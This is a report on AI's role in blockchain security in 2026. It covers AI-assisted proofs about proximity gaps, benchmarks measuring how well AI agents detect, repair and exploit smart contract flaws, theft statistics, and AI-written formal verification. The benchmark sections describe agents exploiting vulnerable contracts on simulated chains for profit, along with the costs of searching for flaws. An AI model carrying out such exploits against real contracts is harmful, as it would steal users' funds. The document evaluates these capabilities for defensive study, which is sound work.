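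The name "proximity gaps" comes from a second shortcut. A proof usually involves many tables, and the verifier saves time by testing a random mixture of them. For example, it might multiply the second table by a random number and add the result to the first. Errors could then cancel. If an entry is 6 too high in the first table and 3 too high in the second, multiplying by −2 hides both errors. A proximity gap is a guarantee that if either table is far from valid, almost every mixture is too, so cancellation seldom hides a bad table.

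In November 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the versions of the conjecture that extended up to capacity. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) later gave a simple counterexample just short of capacity. These results left most of the range between one half and three quarters undecided, so a designer who had assumed the conjecture only at some distance from capacity might still have been right. Some commentators nevertheless called the disproofs a huge blow to SNARKs.

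### What AI-assisted proofs added

The Ethereum Foundation offered the Proximity Prize for settling the question, and *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the problems. On 20 August, the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announced better.codes, an open contest for one case. Contestants use their own AI agents to raise the number of proven bits. Lean checks each proof, and another program checks that nobody has altered the theorem.

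A contestant called nasqret soon proved a result slightly beyond the Johnson radius. For a table of 262,144 entries, half of them redundant, the proof raised the limit from 76,780 errors to 76,790. The increase makes no practical difference, but it showed that the Johnson radius was not a fundamental limit.

Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed the submission's central idea with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, their paper *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* proved that a table with errors almost up to capacity is close to only a limited number of valid tables, and gave a method for finding them all. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) extended this result to proximity gaps. The earlier counterexamples near capacity do not contradict Jeronimo's theorem, because it covers errors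 only up to a fixed distance from capacity. In *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) credit AI assistance for resolving both problems. They needed several long conversations with Claude to understand the proofs, and then wrote a clearer version themselves.

Unlike with OpenAI's October release, published sources connect AI-assisted mathematics here with the security of blockchains. The work mostly helps defenders, because the theorems support much of what designers had assumed. But they don't yet justify 64 checks in a real system. Jeronimo points out that his result does not determine the largest safe error rate, and that it applies only to tables above some size that could be impractically large. The September theorems also cover only prime fields. Some proof systems use binary fields, and in October other researchers found counterexamples for those fields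 to a similar general guarantee beyond the Johnson radius.

A result from November is closer to practical use. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) changes how the verifier mixes tables. With the usual method, each entry can have one multiplier that hides an error there, so a table with about a million entries (2²⁰) can give a cheat about a million useful multipliers out of 2¹²⁸. This leaves 108 bits of soundness. In the new method, the multiplier at position x is α + βx, where α and β are random. The proof can tolerate a single hidden error, and hiding errors at two given positions requires one exact choice of both α and β. For a table of the same size, this part of the proof has about 122 bits of soundness.

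In a small example protocol, the change cuts the prover's response from 80 to 68 kilobytes. Chiesa and colleagues write that it could help two existing proof systems, Flock and leanVM, though either would still need a security analysis of the whole system. They had the idea for the new mixture, and ChatGPT 6 Astra produced the main theorem as soon as they asked. The model also produced every proof in the paper. They checked the work and used the same model to formalize the main theorem in Lean. The formalization does not cover some of the extensions, including one meant for use in real proof systems.

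### How developers responded

The Ethereum Foundation had already decided to rely less on conjectures. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, it wants proof systems to reach 128 bits of provable security by the end of 2026, with 100 bits as an interim target. The proofs must also be no larger than 300 kilobytes, which limits how many checks developers can add. A system with 64 checks, as in the earlier example, would count as having only 64 bits, so it would need about twice as many checks to meet the final target.

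A better theorem would let developers meet that target with shorter proofs. No deployed system is known to have reduced its checks because of the September results, and developers cannot yet determine from the theorems how many checks they could safely drop.

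## How well AI agents find flaws in contract code

Most of the famous losses came from ordinary mistakes in contract code, so better proof systems would have prevented few of them. Companies and universities have spent much of 2026 measuring how well AI agents find such mistakes. An agent in these tests is a language model plus a program, called a scaffold, that lets the model read files, run commands and try again after an error.

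The tests cover detecting, repairing and exploiting flaws. For example, the vending machine contract in the ethereum.org documentation has a line that stops anyone but the owner from collecting the money. If that line were deleted, an agent would have to read the code and report the missing check to detect the flaw. To repair it, the agent would have to restore the check without breaking anything else. Making the function reject every caller would prevent theft, but it would also stop the owner from collecting the money. To exploit the flaw, the agent would have to empty the machine on a private copy of a blockchain, where the coins are worthless.

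### EVMbench at its launch

OpenAI and Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, released EVMbench on 18 February. It contained 120 serious flaws from 40 audits. Most came from Code4rena, which runs contests for independent auditors to find flaws in a project's code. A few came from audits of Tempo, a blockchain for payments.

In detection tests, the agent writes a report on a project's code, and another model judges whether the report contains each known flaw. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested the judge, GPT-5, on altered reports. GPT-5 accepted all 120 reports that still described the right flaw, 3 of 120 that described a wrong one, and 4 of 120 that described a wrong one but opened by insisting they were correct. The judge is accurate enough for comparing agents whose scores are many points apart.

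A repair counts if the project's own tests still pass and a prepared attack no longer works. For exploitation, the grader replays the agent's transactions on a fresh local blockchain and checks how much money moved. These two tasks use fewer flaws, with 45 for repair and 24 for exploitation, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*.

When EVMbench launched, GPT-5.3-Codex had the best scores for exploitation (72%) and repair (41.5%), and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for detection (45.6%), according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. GPT-5, about six months older than GPT-5.3-Codex, scored only 31.9% on exploitation, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*.

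Agents scored higher on exploiting flaws than on detecting them, but the exploit score covers only 24 flaws. An agent trying to drain a contract can also check whether it has succeeded, while an agent writing an audit report is not told how many flaws there are. OpenAI found that some agents stopped after finding the first one.

### What hints did for searching and repairing

EVMbench also tested agents with hints about where the flaw was. The share of flaws they repaired rose from 39% to 94%, and the share they exploited rose from 63% to 96%. The hints therefore turned about nine in ten of the failed repairs into successes, and EVMbench concludes that finding flaws is the main difficulty.

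A hint can also give away part of the repair, though. Someone who knows that a contract fails to check who is calling it, for example, has little left to work out. Peng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 repaired 90% of the flaws when it was told which mechanism was broken.

Repair looks much harder in a test based on real thefts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 thefts for *CyberChainBench* and used 94 of them for the repair task. A successful repair had to stop the original attack and still allow transactions that ordinary users had made in the past. The researchers told the agents which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had, and gave them the thief's transactions, but GPT-5.5 still repaired only 23.4% of the contracts. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its repairs did so without blocking legitimate transactions.

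The agents had only 30 minutes, which may explain part of the difference from EVMbench. Another likely reason is that EVMbench relies on each project's own tests. Those tests may not cover everything users do, so a repair can pass them and still break the contract for some users.

Most of the 541 contracts also had no easy way to install a repair, because only 153 used a proxy.

### OpenZeppelin's objections

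In March, the auditing firm OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that models might already have seen the answers, because EVMbench draws mainly on public contests from 2024 and 2025. According to OpenZeppelin, Claude Opus 4.6's training data ends in May 2025 and GPT-5.2's ends in August 2025. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 audits are from before August 2025. EVMbench blocks internet access during the test, but models keep what they learned in training.

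OpenZeppelin also checked some of the later audits, where memorization was less of a concern, and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit. All four were in Tempo's contracts. One would supposedly let a user cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract won't cancel an order without one. Another depended on a subtraction producing a huge positive number instead of a negative one. Older versions of Solidity, the language of most Ethereum contracts, allowed this, but the version used here cancels the transaction.

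An agent that correctly judged this code to be safe would lose points. These were four of 120 flaws, so they could change a detection score by at most 3.3 percentage points. In the exploit task, each flaw is worth about four points, so a few errors there would matter more. OpenZeppelin reviewed only part of the collection and warned that there might be more errors. The firm sells audits and was working on its own AI tools, so it had an interest in the outcome, but anybody can check its objections against the contracts' code.

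OpenAI's announcement now gives 117 flaws instead of 120 and slightly different exploit scores, 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 33.3% for GPT-5. It does not explain the changes. OpenZeppelin disputed four flaws, but the total fell by three, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was responding to the objections.

Some evidence suggests that agents do better on flaws they read about in training. In Huang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified 36.3% of the flaws behind thefts before 2025, but only 20.9% of those behind later ones. Its exploit score fell much less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. You would expect this if the model had read about the older thefts, because a news report may name the faulty function but seldom contains a working attack. The later flaws may also have been harder to find.

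Huang and colleagues treat every theft since the start of 2025 as too recent to be in the models' training data. This conflicts with the training cutoff dates that OpenZeppelin gives for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both of which were tested. If some models' training data did include these later thefts, the drop in scores from earlier to later thefts understates how much memorization helps.

### The latest scores

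The most recent EVMbench detection scores are in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They published in September but tested models available at the end of May, so the scores do not cover the internal model behind OpenAI's October mathematics results. They used the original 120 flaws, including the disputed ones.

Each agent ran twice, once on its own and once with access to 83 "skills". A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them, such as a checklist of common mistakes in contracts.

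| Model | Flaws found alone (of 120) | Flaws found with skills (of 120) | Findings that matched a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 97 | 29% alone, 33% with skills |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 64 | 20% alone, 19% with skills |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 | 50 | 28% alone, 26% with skills |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 | 41 | 12% alone, 13% with skills |

GPT-5.5 came out two months after EVMbench and found 66% of the flaws on its own, compared with the best score of 46% when the benchmark launched. With skills, it found 81%. It opened at least one skill in each of the 40 audits, so the instructions probably helped. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened any, which suggests that it found two more flaws with skills available only by chance.

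The last column matters to anyone who has to act on the results. With skills, GPT-5.5 reported 293 problems in 40 projects, or about seven per project, of which only two or three matched a known flaw. The rest could be false alarms or real flaws the original auditors missed. OpenAI acknowledges it has no reliable way to tell these apart, so a person has to investigate them, as zkSecurity's staff did with the OpenVM flaw.

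The agents did worse on the flaws that earned the most prize money. GPT-5.5 with skills found 81% of the flaws, but those accounted for only 71% of the money. Claude Opus 4.8 on its own found 52% of the flaws, which accounted for 26% of the money. Contests generally pay more for a flaw that few people report, so the agents seem to have missed many of the flaws that human auditors also found hard to spot.

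Gao and colleagues quote Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, who wrote in May that "coding agents are superhuman at finding vulnerabilities". EVMbench cannot show whether he is right, because its answer key contains only flaws that people found. An agent that found all of them would only match the combined work of the projects' auditors. But a single auditor would rarely find them all, so an agent that finds 97 may well be better than most individual auditors.

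Small differences between models' scores mean little. When Peng and colleagues ran three models in more than one scaffold, the choice of scaffold changed detection scores by up to five points. They also repeated the exploit task with GPT-5.3-Codex at four levels of reasoning effort. The model scored between 41% and 50%, compared with 72% at the launch, and the highest effort did not give the best score.

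### Exploiting contracts that thieves had already robbed

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who worked in research programs including one run by Anthropic, measured agents by how much money they could take. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, consists of 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent receives a contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain from the time of the theft. It has an hour to write a program that makes a profit.

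With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. For a fairer test, the researchers looked only at contracts that were robbed after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 such contracts, for $3.7 million.

Agents that succeed at the same exploit can take different amounts of money, which a success rate doesn't measure. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited a token called FPC, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus took $3.5 million, because Opus also attacked other pools with the same weakness.

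Dollar totals can depend on very few contracts. Xiao and colleagues report that the amount models could take from recently robbed contracts doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. Two contracts account for 92% of the value that agents took in this part of the test, so the trend depends heavily on when models became able to exploit those two.

They also conclude that agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own. This applies only to the kinds of theft in the benchmark, which excludes stolen keys and social engineering. The agents were also given the contracts to attack, whereas a thief has to choose from millions.

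Peng and colleagues got a very different result when they tested five agents on 22 thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the models to have read about them. None of the agents managed a profitable exploit in 110 attempts, even with six hours for each, although the best agent had found 65% of the flaws in a separate detection test. According to the paper, the agents often gave up after repeated failures or did not understand how the contract interacted with others.

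The two tests gave agents very different amounts of help. SCONE-bench provided information about token balances, a tool for finding the best trades, and a starting balance of a million ether or the equivalent on another blockchain. Very few thieves have that much, although some contracts lend very large sums for the length of a single transaction. Peng and colleagues' agents had to gather information from the blockchain and obtain the tokens they needed. Their failures suggest that agents could not yet carry out a whole attack reliably in March. However, two of the five had scored about 60% on EVMbench's exploit task, so the setup may partly explain why none succeeded.

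Huang and colleagues' exploit test, published in June, falls between these two. It gave agents the faulty function and the type of flaw, but they still had to write the attack. GPT-5.5's average score was 43.7%. A contract counted fully if the agent made at least as much as the original thief, and proportionally if it made less. Across 200 contracts, GPT-5.5 made $57.4 million in simulated profits and cost $2.39 per contract to run.

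That leaves out the cost of finding a vulnerable contract in the first place, which Xiao and colleagues did measure.

### Two new flaws for $3,476

In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts deployed over the previous six months on Binance Smart Chain, another blockchain that runs EVM contracts. They kept only standard tokens that had traded in September, had public source code, and had at least $1,000 available for trading on exchanges.

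Both agents found the same two flaws. In one contract, a function meant only to estimate a user's rewards could also change the user's balance. The other contract, a service for launching tokens, could pay fees to the wrong person if a token's creator had not named a recipient. On a private copy of the blockchain, the agents' exploits made $3,694, about $2,500 of it from the faulty rewards function.

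Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 per contract. Subtracting that total from $3,694 leaves $218, or $109 per flaw. So an agent could find unreported flaws worth more than the cost of the search, but this does not show that a thief could make a living this way.

The $3,476 covers only GPT-5's computing. It excludes the work of building the agent and choosing the contracts, and the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5. A thief would also have to turn stolen tokens into spendable money and avoid arrest.

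The profit came from only two flaws, so it could easily have been very different. If GPT-5 had missed the smaller one, it would have lost almost $1,000. If it had found the larger one in June, when more money was at stake, that flaw alone could have brought in nearly $19,000.

Other people were looking for the same flaws. The developers of the rewards contract did not answer the researchers' messages. While the researchers were arranging a rescue, an anonymous person recovered the funds and returned them to their owners. The researchers could not find a way to contact the developer of the token service, and four days after the agents found the service's flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

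The cost of such a search is likely to fall. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. The same reduction may not apply to the whole search, because the measurement covers only successful exploits and most of the $3,476 was spent on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing. If it did apply, the search would cost about $1,040, and the same two flaws would leave a profit of roughly $2,650.

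Developers have a large cost advantage over thieves. In this experiment, a thief would pay to search more than 1,400 contracts for every flaw found, while a developer would pay about $1.22 to check one contract. The repair is also cheap if the agent finds a real flaw before the contract holds any money.

A developer may trust a clean report even when the code has flaws. One EVMbench audit covers Sequence, a wallet system with two known flaws. Peng and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model, scaffold and settings, and none found either flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 described the mechanism involved in one of them as secure.

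### Whether AI caused the thefts of 2026

On 8 December, Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026) reported that thieves had taken $8.84 billion in 377 incidents by the end of November. The figures are from Immunefi, which runs reward programs for people who report flaws. The article is AI-generated, with a human editor overseeing it.

Stolen private keys and attacks on infrastructure (the systems around the contracts) account for $7.3 billion, or 83%, of that loss. Contract flaws found by AI could therefore account for at most 17%. AI may have helped some thieves steal keys, but that would not be evidence of how well it finds flaws in contracts.

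AI could more plausibly explain the number of thefts than the amount stolen. DeepStrike, which sells security testing, cites figures from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs showing that smart contract exploits made up 125 of 207 incidents (60%) in the first half of 2026. Attacks on infrastructure made up 15% of the incidents but 76% of the losses.

The Defiant's *Q2 2026 Sets All-Time High for DeFi Hack Count With ~70 Exploits* counted about 70 thefts from April to mid-June 2026 in decentralized finance (DeFi), where contracts do the work of banks and exchanges. The count, based on data from the tracking site DefiLlama, was about twice the previous quarterly record. The thieves took roughly $746 million. Two thefts in April, from Drift Protocol and KelpDAO, made up $578 million of this, and the others averaged about $2.5 million each.

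These sources count different things, so you can't combine their totals. For example, Immunefi put losses at $680 million for DeFi in 2025 and $8.84 billion for the whole industry in 2026. Basis Desk describes the industry-wide rise as nearly threefold, but comparing those two figures would suggest a thirteenfold increase.

You would expect many small thefts if AI had made it cheap to search contracts for flaws. A person is unlikely to spend a week studying a contract that holds $2,000, but an agent can check it for a dollar or two. The timing of the thefts also fits, since agents became much better at this work between late 2025 and the spring of 2026.

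But there are other explanations. Thieves can copy a published attack and try it on similar contracts, and tracking sites may have become better at noticing small losses. The trend towards smaller thefts also started earlier. By Immunefi's figures, the median DeFi loss fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025, yet in early 2025 the best models could still exploit almost none of the newer contracts in SCONE-bench.

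No published total separates thefts that involved AI from those that did not. A blockchain records what a transaction did, but not how its sender found the flaw. The thief who robbed the token service in Xiao and colleagues' experiment may have used an agent or just read the code. Better evidence could come from thieves' computers after an arrest, or from AI companies' records of how people used their models. A sudden rise in thefts from old contracts that had gone years without one would also suggest a new way of finding flaws, though it wouldn't show that AI was involved.

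Security firms have been more confident than these figures justify, and they disagree with one another. After EVMbench's launch, Cantina wrote that once an agent has a clear target, "the final mile of exploitation executes reliably". It based this on a test with 24 flaws. Peng and colleagues, one of whom works at the security firm BlockSec, argue that agents cannot replace human judgment and recommend using them for a first check before a human audit. Both firms sell security services, and customers might buy more of them if they fear AI attackers or doubt AI auditors. OpenAI's announcement of EVMbench encouraged developers to use AI for audits, which would bring business to OpenAI.

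Immunefi also reported that researchers using AI had found 37 critical flaws in November. This is more direct evidence of AI's effect than the theft totals, because the researchers could say how they found the flaws. Nobody knows how many of those flaws thieves would have found if the researchers hadn't.

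## Formal verification and repeated audits as defences

An AI agent that searches a contract for flaws can miss one, and a clean report looks the same either way. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. For years it was too expensive for most contract developers. Park writes in *You Can Formally Verify Your Smart Contract Today. Here's How* that proving a sizeable project correct by hand used to take several person-years, but AI models can now write the proofs.

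### Checking an exchange pool before deployment

Suppose an exchange contract holds 1,000 units each of two tokens. A user trades by adding one token and taking out the other, and the product of the two balances, initially 1,000,000, must never fall. If a user adds 100 of the first token, the exact payment is 90.909 of the second, because that leaves 909.091 in the contract and 1,100 × 909.091 is 1,000,000. The EVM has no fractions, so the contract has to pay either 90 or 91.

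The developer first writes the specification. Let x and y be the balances before the trade, a the amount the user adds, and p the amount the contract pays out. For every trade:

(x + a)(y − p) ≥ xy

The next step is to translate the code into logic. If the programmer divided a × y by x + a and rounded up, then p is the smallest whole number for which p(x + a) ≥ ay. The translation is easy to get wrong. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) warns that an AI translator may leave out a branch of the code or use inconsistent sizes for numbers. The solver would then check a slightly different program.

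The solver looks for whole numbers that fit the translated code but break the specification. If it finds some, it returns them as a counterexample, and the developer sees something like this before the contract holds any money:

| | Before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Second token | 1,000 | 909 |
| Product | 1,000,000 | 999,900 |

The contract paid 91, which is 0.091 too much. The loss is tiny, but a trader could repeat it. An ordinary test could easily have missed the error. If the developer had tested a trade of 250, the faulty code would have passed, because the exact payment is 200 and needs no rounding.

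Rounding down fixes the problem. The contract then pays 90, and the product rises to 1,001,000. The solver now finds no counterexample, and a short proof shows that none exists for any pool or trade. When the code rounds down, p(x + a) is at most ay, so (x + a)(y − p) is at least (x + a)y − ay, which equals xy.

An AI model's counterexample may not be real, so it has to be checked. In *Neuroforger* (2026), a program checks it for type errors and then executes it.

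A solver can also run out of time without finding a proof or a counterexample. *Hybrid Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference* (Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap, 2026) describes a function that computes a power by repeated multiplication. The solver could not determine whether any multiplication could produce too large a number. An AI agent then proved that the last product is always the largest, so the solver had to consider only that one, and the check succeeded.

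### A proof that failed for a good reason

Park's example is a vault, a contract that takes deposits of one token and issues shares in return. The property to prove was that the amount of money behind each share never falls unless the vault loses money. In the first design, anyone who deposited into a vault with no outstanding shares got one share per token.

The agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, could not prove the property and returned a sequence of events that violates it. Alice deposits 7 tokens and gets 7 shares. The vault earns 1 token. Alice then withdraws 7 tokens, which uses up all her shares because of rounding, so the vault still holds one token but has no shares outstanding. The next depositor adds 5 tokens and gets 5 shares, as if the vault were new, although it holds 6 tokens.

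The programmer had written the starting-price rule for new vaults, but it also applied to any vault that had emptied. Park removed this special case by adding small constants to both totals in the formula. The agent then proved the property in about 150 lines. Park checked that each theorem stated the right property, but did not read most of the proofs.

Finding a design flaw this way takes little work, because it can be done before anyone has written the contract. But Park proved the theorem about a Lean model of the vault, and the code that runs on Ethereum could still differ from that model.

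### Whether mathematical skill carries over

After the geometry result in May, Miller wrote in the cryptocurrency press that it had implications for smart contracts. The most direct way it could is through formal verification. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that because AI has helped to solve several of Erdős's problems and translate modern proofs into Lean, it should also be able to automate the slowest part of verifying software. Galois sells this kind of work, but Kleppmann (2025) had made a similar case in *Prediction* before the geometry result. He pointed out that a model's false statements do little harm here, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

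The same tools also work for mathematics and smart contract verification. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, as Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean*, notes from a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A model that has learned to write Lean proofs about prime numbers can also write them about a token's balances.

Autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary proofs into Lean, improved very quickly in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in May, Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks was full of errors. By September, a swarm of agents at Anthropic had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose original version took people months to check. The agents wrote about 13 million lines in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, the same job took 30 hours. Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers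 while translating the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that no single person had fully understood.

Real software provides more direct evidence. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs are limited to 239 specified ways into the code, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of the computer. They also show only that the programs don't crash or misuse memory, a standard the faulty exchange pool would have met even while paying out 91.

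Grieskamp and colleagues at Aptos Labs tested agents on code written in Move, another language for smart contracts. The agents had to write specifications for 26 pieces of code, 24 of them from Aptos's own blockchain framework, and prove that the code met them. To catch vague specifications, the researchers made altered copies of the code and hid them from the agents. A specification counted as complete only if it ruled out every altered copy.

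The stronger of two models completed 103 of 104 runs, and the cheaper one completed 93%. The cheaper model fell behind mainly on one task, which needed an argument about permutations with several intermediate lemmas. This is limited evidence that mathematical ability itself matters, as the argument from the geometry result requires. Adding a conventional tool that derives specifications mechanically cut the cost by 11–21%.

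### Thirty-five contracts proved in Lean

The largest test on real Ethereum contracts is *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026), in which AI agents proved theorems about 35 contracts without changing the contracts' source code. The 35 include core contracts of the exchange Uniswap, the lending services Morpho and Compound, and the wallet Safe.

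A compiler turns source code into bytecode, the instructions that the EVM runs. Most verification of source code assumes that the compiler works correctly. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou wanted to remove that assumption by proving theorems about the bytecode.

For each contract, a script drafts a specification in a readable language called Stele, usually from the source code. An agent fills the gaps, runs the specification and the bytecode on thousands of random inputs, and corrects the specification where the results differ. A second agent then proves in Lean that the specification allows everything the bytecode can do, except running out of gas (the fee allowance for computation). The proof must also cover calls to other contracts, whatever code those contracts contain.

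The researchers measured nine of the larger contracts in detail. GPT-6 Astra proved all nine, in six to 35 hours each. Four needed only the initial prompt, and people gave between two and six inputs for each of the others. The whole evaluation ran within a month on two $200 subscriptions. That flat price doesn't reflect the amount of computing used, since the nine proofs alone involved rereading about 3.8 billion tokens of earlier text. But $400 is still far less than several years of an expert's time would cost.

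The work also revealed a known bug in the Solidity compiler. In rare cases, when a contract replaced a long piece of stored data, some of the old data remained. The random tests did not catch this, but agents found it in two contracts while comparing the specification with the bytecode. The researchers recompiled both with a corrected compiler, so their proofs do not cover the deployed versions. For five of the nine contracts, the bytecode matches a deployed contract almost exactly.

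These theorems show that a contract's bytecode matches its specification, so auditors can ignore the compiler, but they do not establish that the contract is safe. The specification for the Uniswap v3 pool is 1,684 lines long, compared with 1,611 for the source code, and is essentially the same program in another language. If the programmers had rounded a payment the wrong way, the specification would probably round it the wrong way too, and the proof would still succeed.

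Showing that a contract is safe requires a second proof that its specification preserves an invariant, such as the one for the exchange pool. The researchers proved this for a simple token, where the total supply must equal the sum of all balances, and then extended the result to the bytecode. They did not do this for Uniswap or the other large contracts. Combining this method with proofs like Park's would give a complete argument from the invariant to the running code, and nothing in either study suggests that this is infeasible.

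People still had to check what the agents were proving. Four of the nine theorems have extra conditions, some of which the agents asked for when a proof got stuck. Most are harmless. For example, one excludes transactions with millions of times more gas than a block can supply. Another excludes calls to one Uniswap function that request an absurdly large number of entries, because the real contract returns a malformed answer to them. But a careless reviewer could have approved a condition that excluded something important.

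The proofs also depend on a correct model of the EVM in Lean. Two of them stalled because the model returned nothing when a contract read 264 bytes or more from memory, and people had to fix the model. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so it should be checked occasionally too.

### What a proof leaves out

The exchange pool's invariant is incomplete. A contract that took the user's 100 tokens and paid nothing would satisfy it, since the product would rise to 1,100,000. The developer also has to specify the minimum a trader should receive, who can withdraw deposits, and much more, because a solver checks only the requirements it is given.

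AI can write specifications too, but these are less reliable than its proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several measurements. In one test, models' descriptions of real systems were almost always valid in form but matched the code only about 46% of the time. In another, 89.5% of an agent's translations of mathematical statements into Lean compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

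One of their examples shows how such an error can go unnoticed. A model had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated claim is vacuously true, and Lean accepts a proof of it. A contract's specification could fail in the same way if it assumed a state that the contract never reaches.

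Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with specifications, but people who are keener on AI-written proofs reach the same conclusion. Park also thinks the hard part is now choosing the right property. *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (Hirai, 2026) recommends simpler programming languages, which people can compare with their formal definitions in a few pages.

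Outside price data is another gap. Suppose a lending contract calculates its price by dividing one of the exchange pool's balances by the other. Someone who adds 1,000 of the first token receives 500 of the second, leaving 2,000 and 500 in the pool. The product is still 1,000,000, so the invariant holds, but the price has risen from 1 to 4. The lending contract could then lend far too much, even if it had its own proof that no loan exceeds the value of its collateral. Both theorems would be true, but the contract would have wrongly treated the pool's price as the market price.

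Stolen keys are the largest gap in these defences, at least by money lost. Even if a proof shows that only the owner can empty a contract, a thief with the owner's key can still empty it, because the contract identifies the owner by that key. Perfect contract code would have prevented few of the key thefts and infrastructure attacks that caused most of the losses in 2026.

Ordinary software shows the same pattern. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an account of testing a program that agents had built and proved correct. In 105 million runs, the test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover, including one in the software that runs Lean programs.

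The claim from May is partly right. Skill at proof carries over to proving properties of contracts, and the evidence for this became much stronger during the year. It carries over less well to deciding what to prove, and it does not protect keys. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has suggested a design that fits these limits. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he would formally verify a small core and keep the less important parts separate, so that their errors can do less damage.

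### Why one audit is no longer enough

An audit shows only what its reviewers could find at the time. The code stays the same afterwards, but the models available to thieves keep improving. zkSecurity, for example, found the OpenVM flaw only after its earlier scans had missed it. If the firm had stopped after the first scan, somebody else might have found it first.

kirancodes.me makes the general argument that finding security bugs is becoming very cheap, while most of the software in use was never built to withstand so much searching. Contracts are especially exposed because anyone can read their bytecode and, often, their source code. A thief can run a new model on them the day it comes out, so the developers should do so as early as they can.

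Passing a single audit does not guarantee that code is safe. In February, a bug in AI-written code cost users of the lending service Moonwell nearly $2.7 million. A Moonwell engineer said the code had passed an audit by the security firm Halborn, according to DL News' *OpenAI releases crypto security tool as Claude blamed for $2.7m Moonwell bug*.

Repeated scans with the same model find fewer flaws than independent scans would. If each run had a 40% chance of finding a flaw and the runs were independent, three runs would find it 78% of the time. But runs of one model tend to miss the same flaws, and sometimes different models do too, as in the Sequence audit. A new model, a different firm or a different method is therefore more useful than another run of the same model.

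Some audit work can be reused when the code changes. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the firm Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a virtual machine for zero-knowledge proofs. Over six months, its AI agents built a model of the machine in Lean and analysis tools that the firm can run again. The tools found an unchecked value that would have let a dishonest prover forge signatures and steal funds, and the Lean work produced 95 proofs about Miden's core library.

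Proofs last longer than audits in one respect, because the theorem about the exchange pool will still be true when thieves have better models. The proof has to be redone when the code changes, but this has also become quick. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou worked through several past versions of the Safe wallet, and an agent repaired the proof in under two hours each time, compared with 18 hours for the original. Adapting the proof to the compiler's other method of generating bytecode was much harder, taking 11 hours and 14 human inputs.

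A team that has formally verified its contract can use later audits to check what the proof assumes, such as the price source, the administrators' keys and the specification. These can go wrong even if the contract's code doesn't change. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports that auditors are using formal methods more as AI gets better at them, so auditors may soon offer formal verification and audits as one service.

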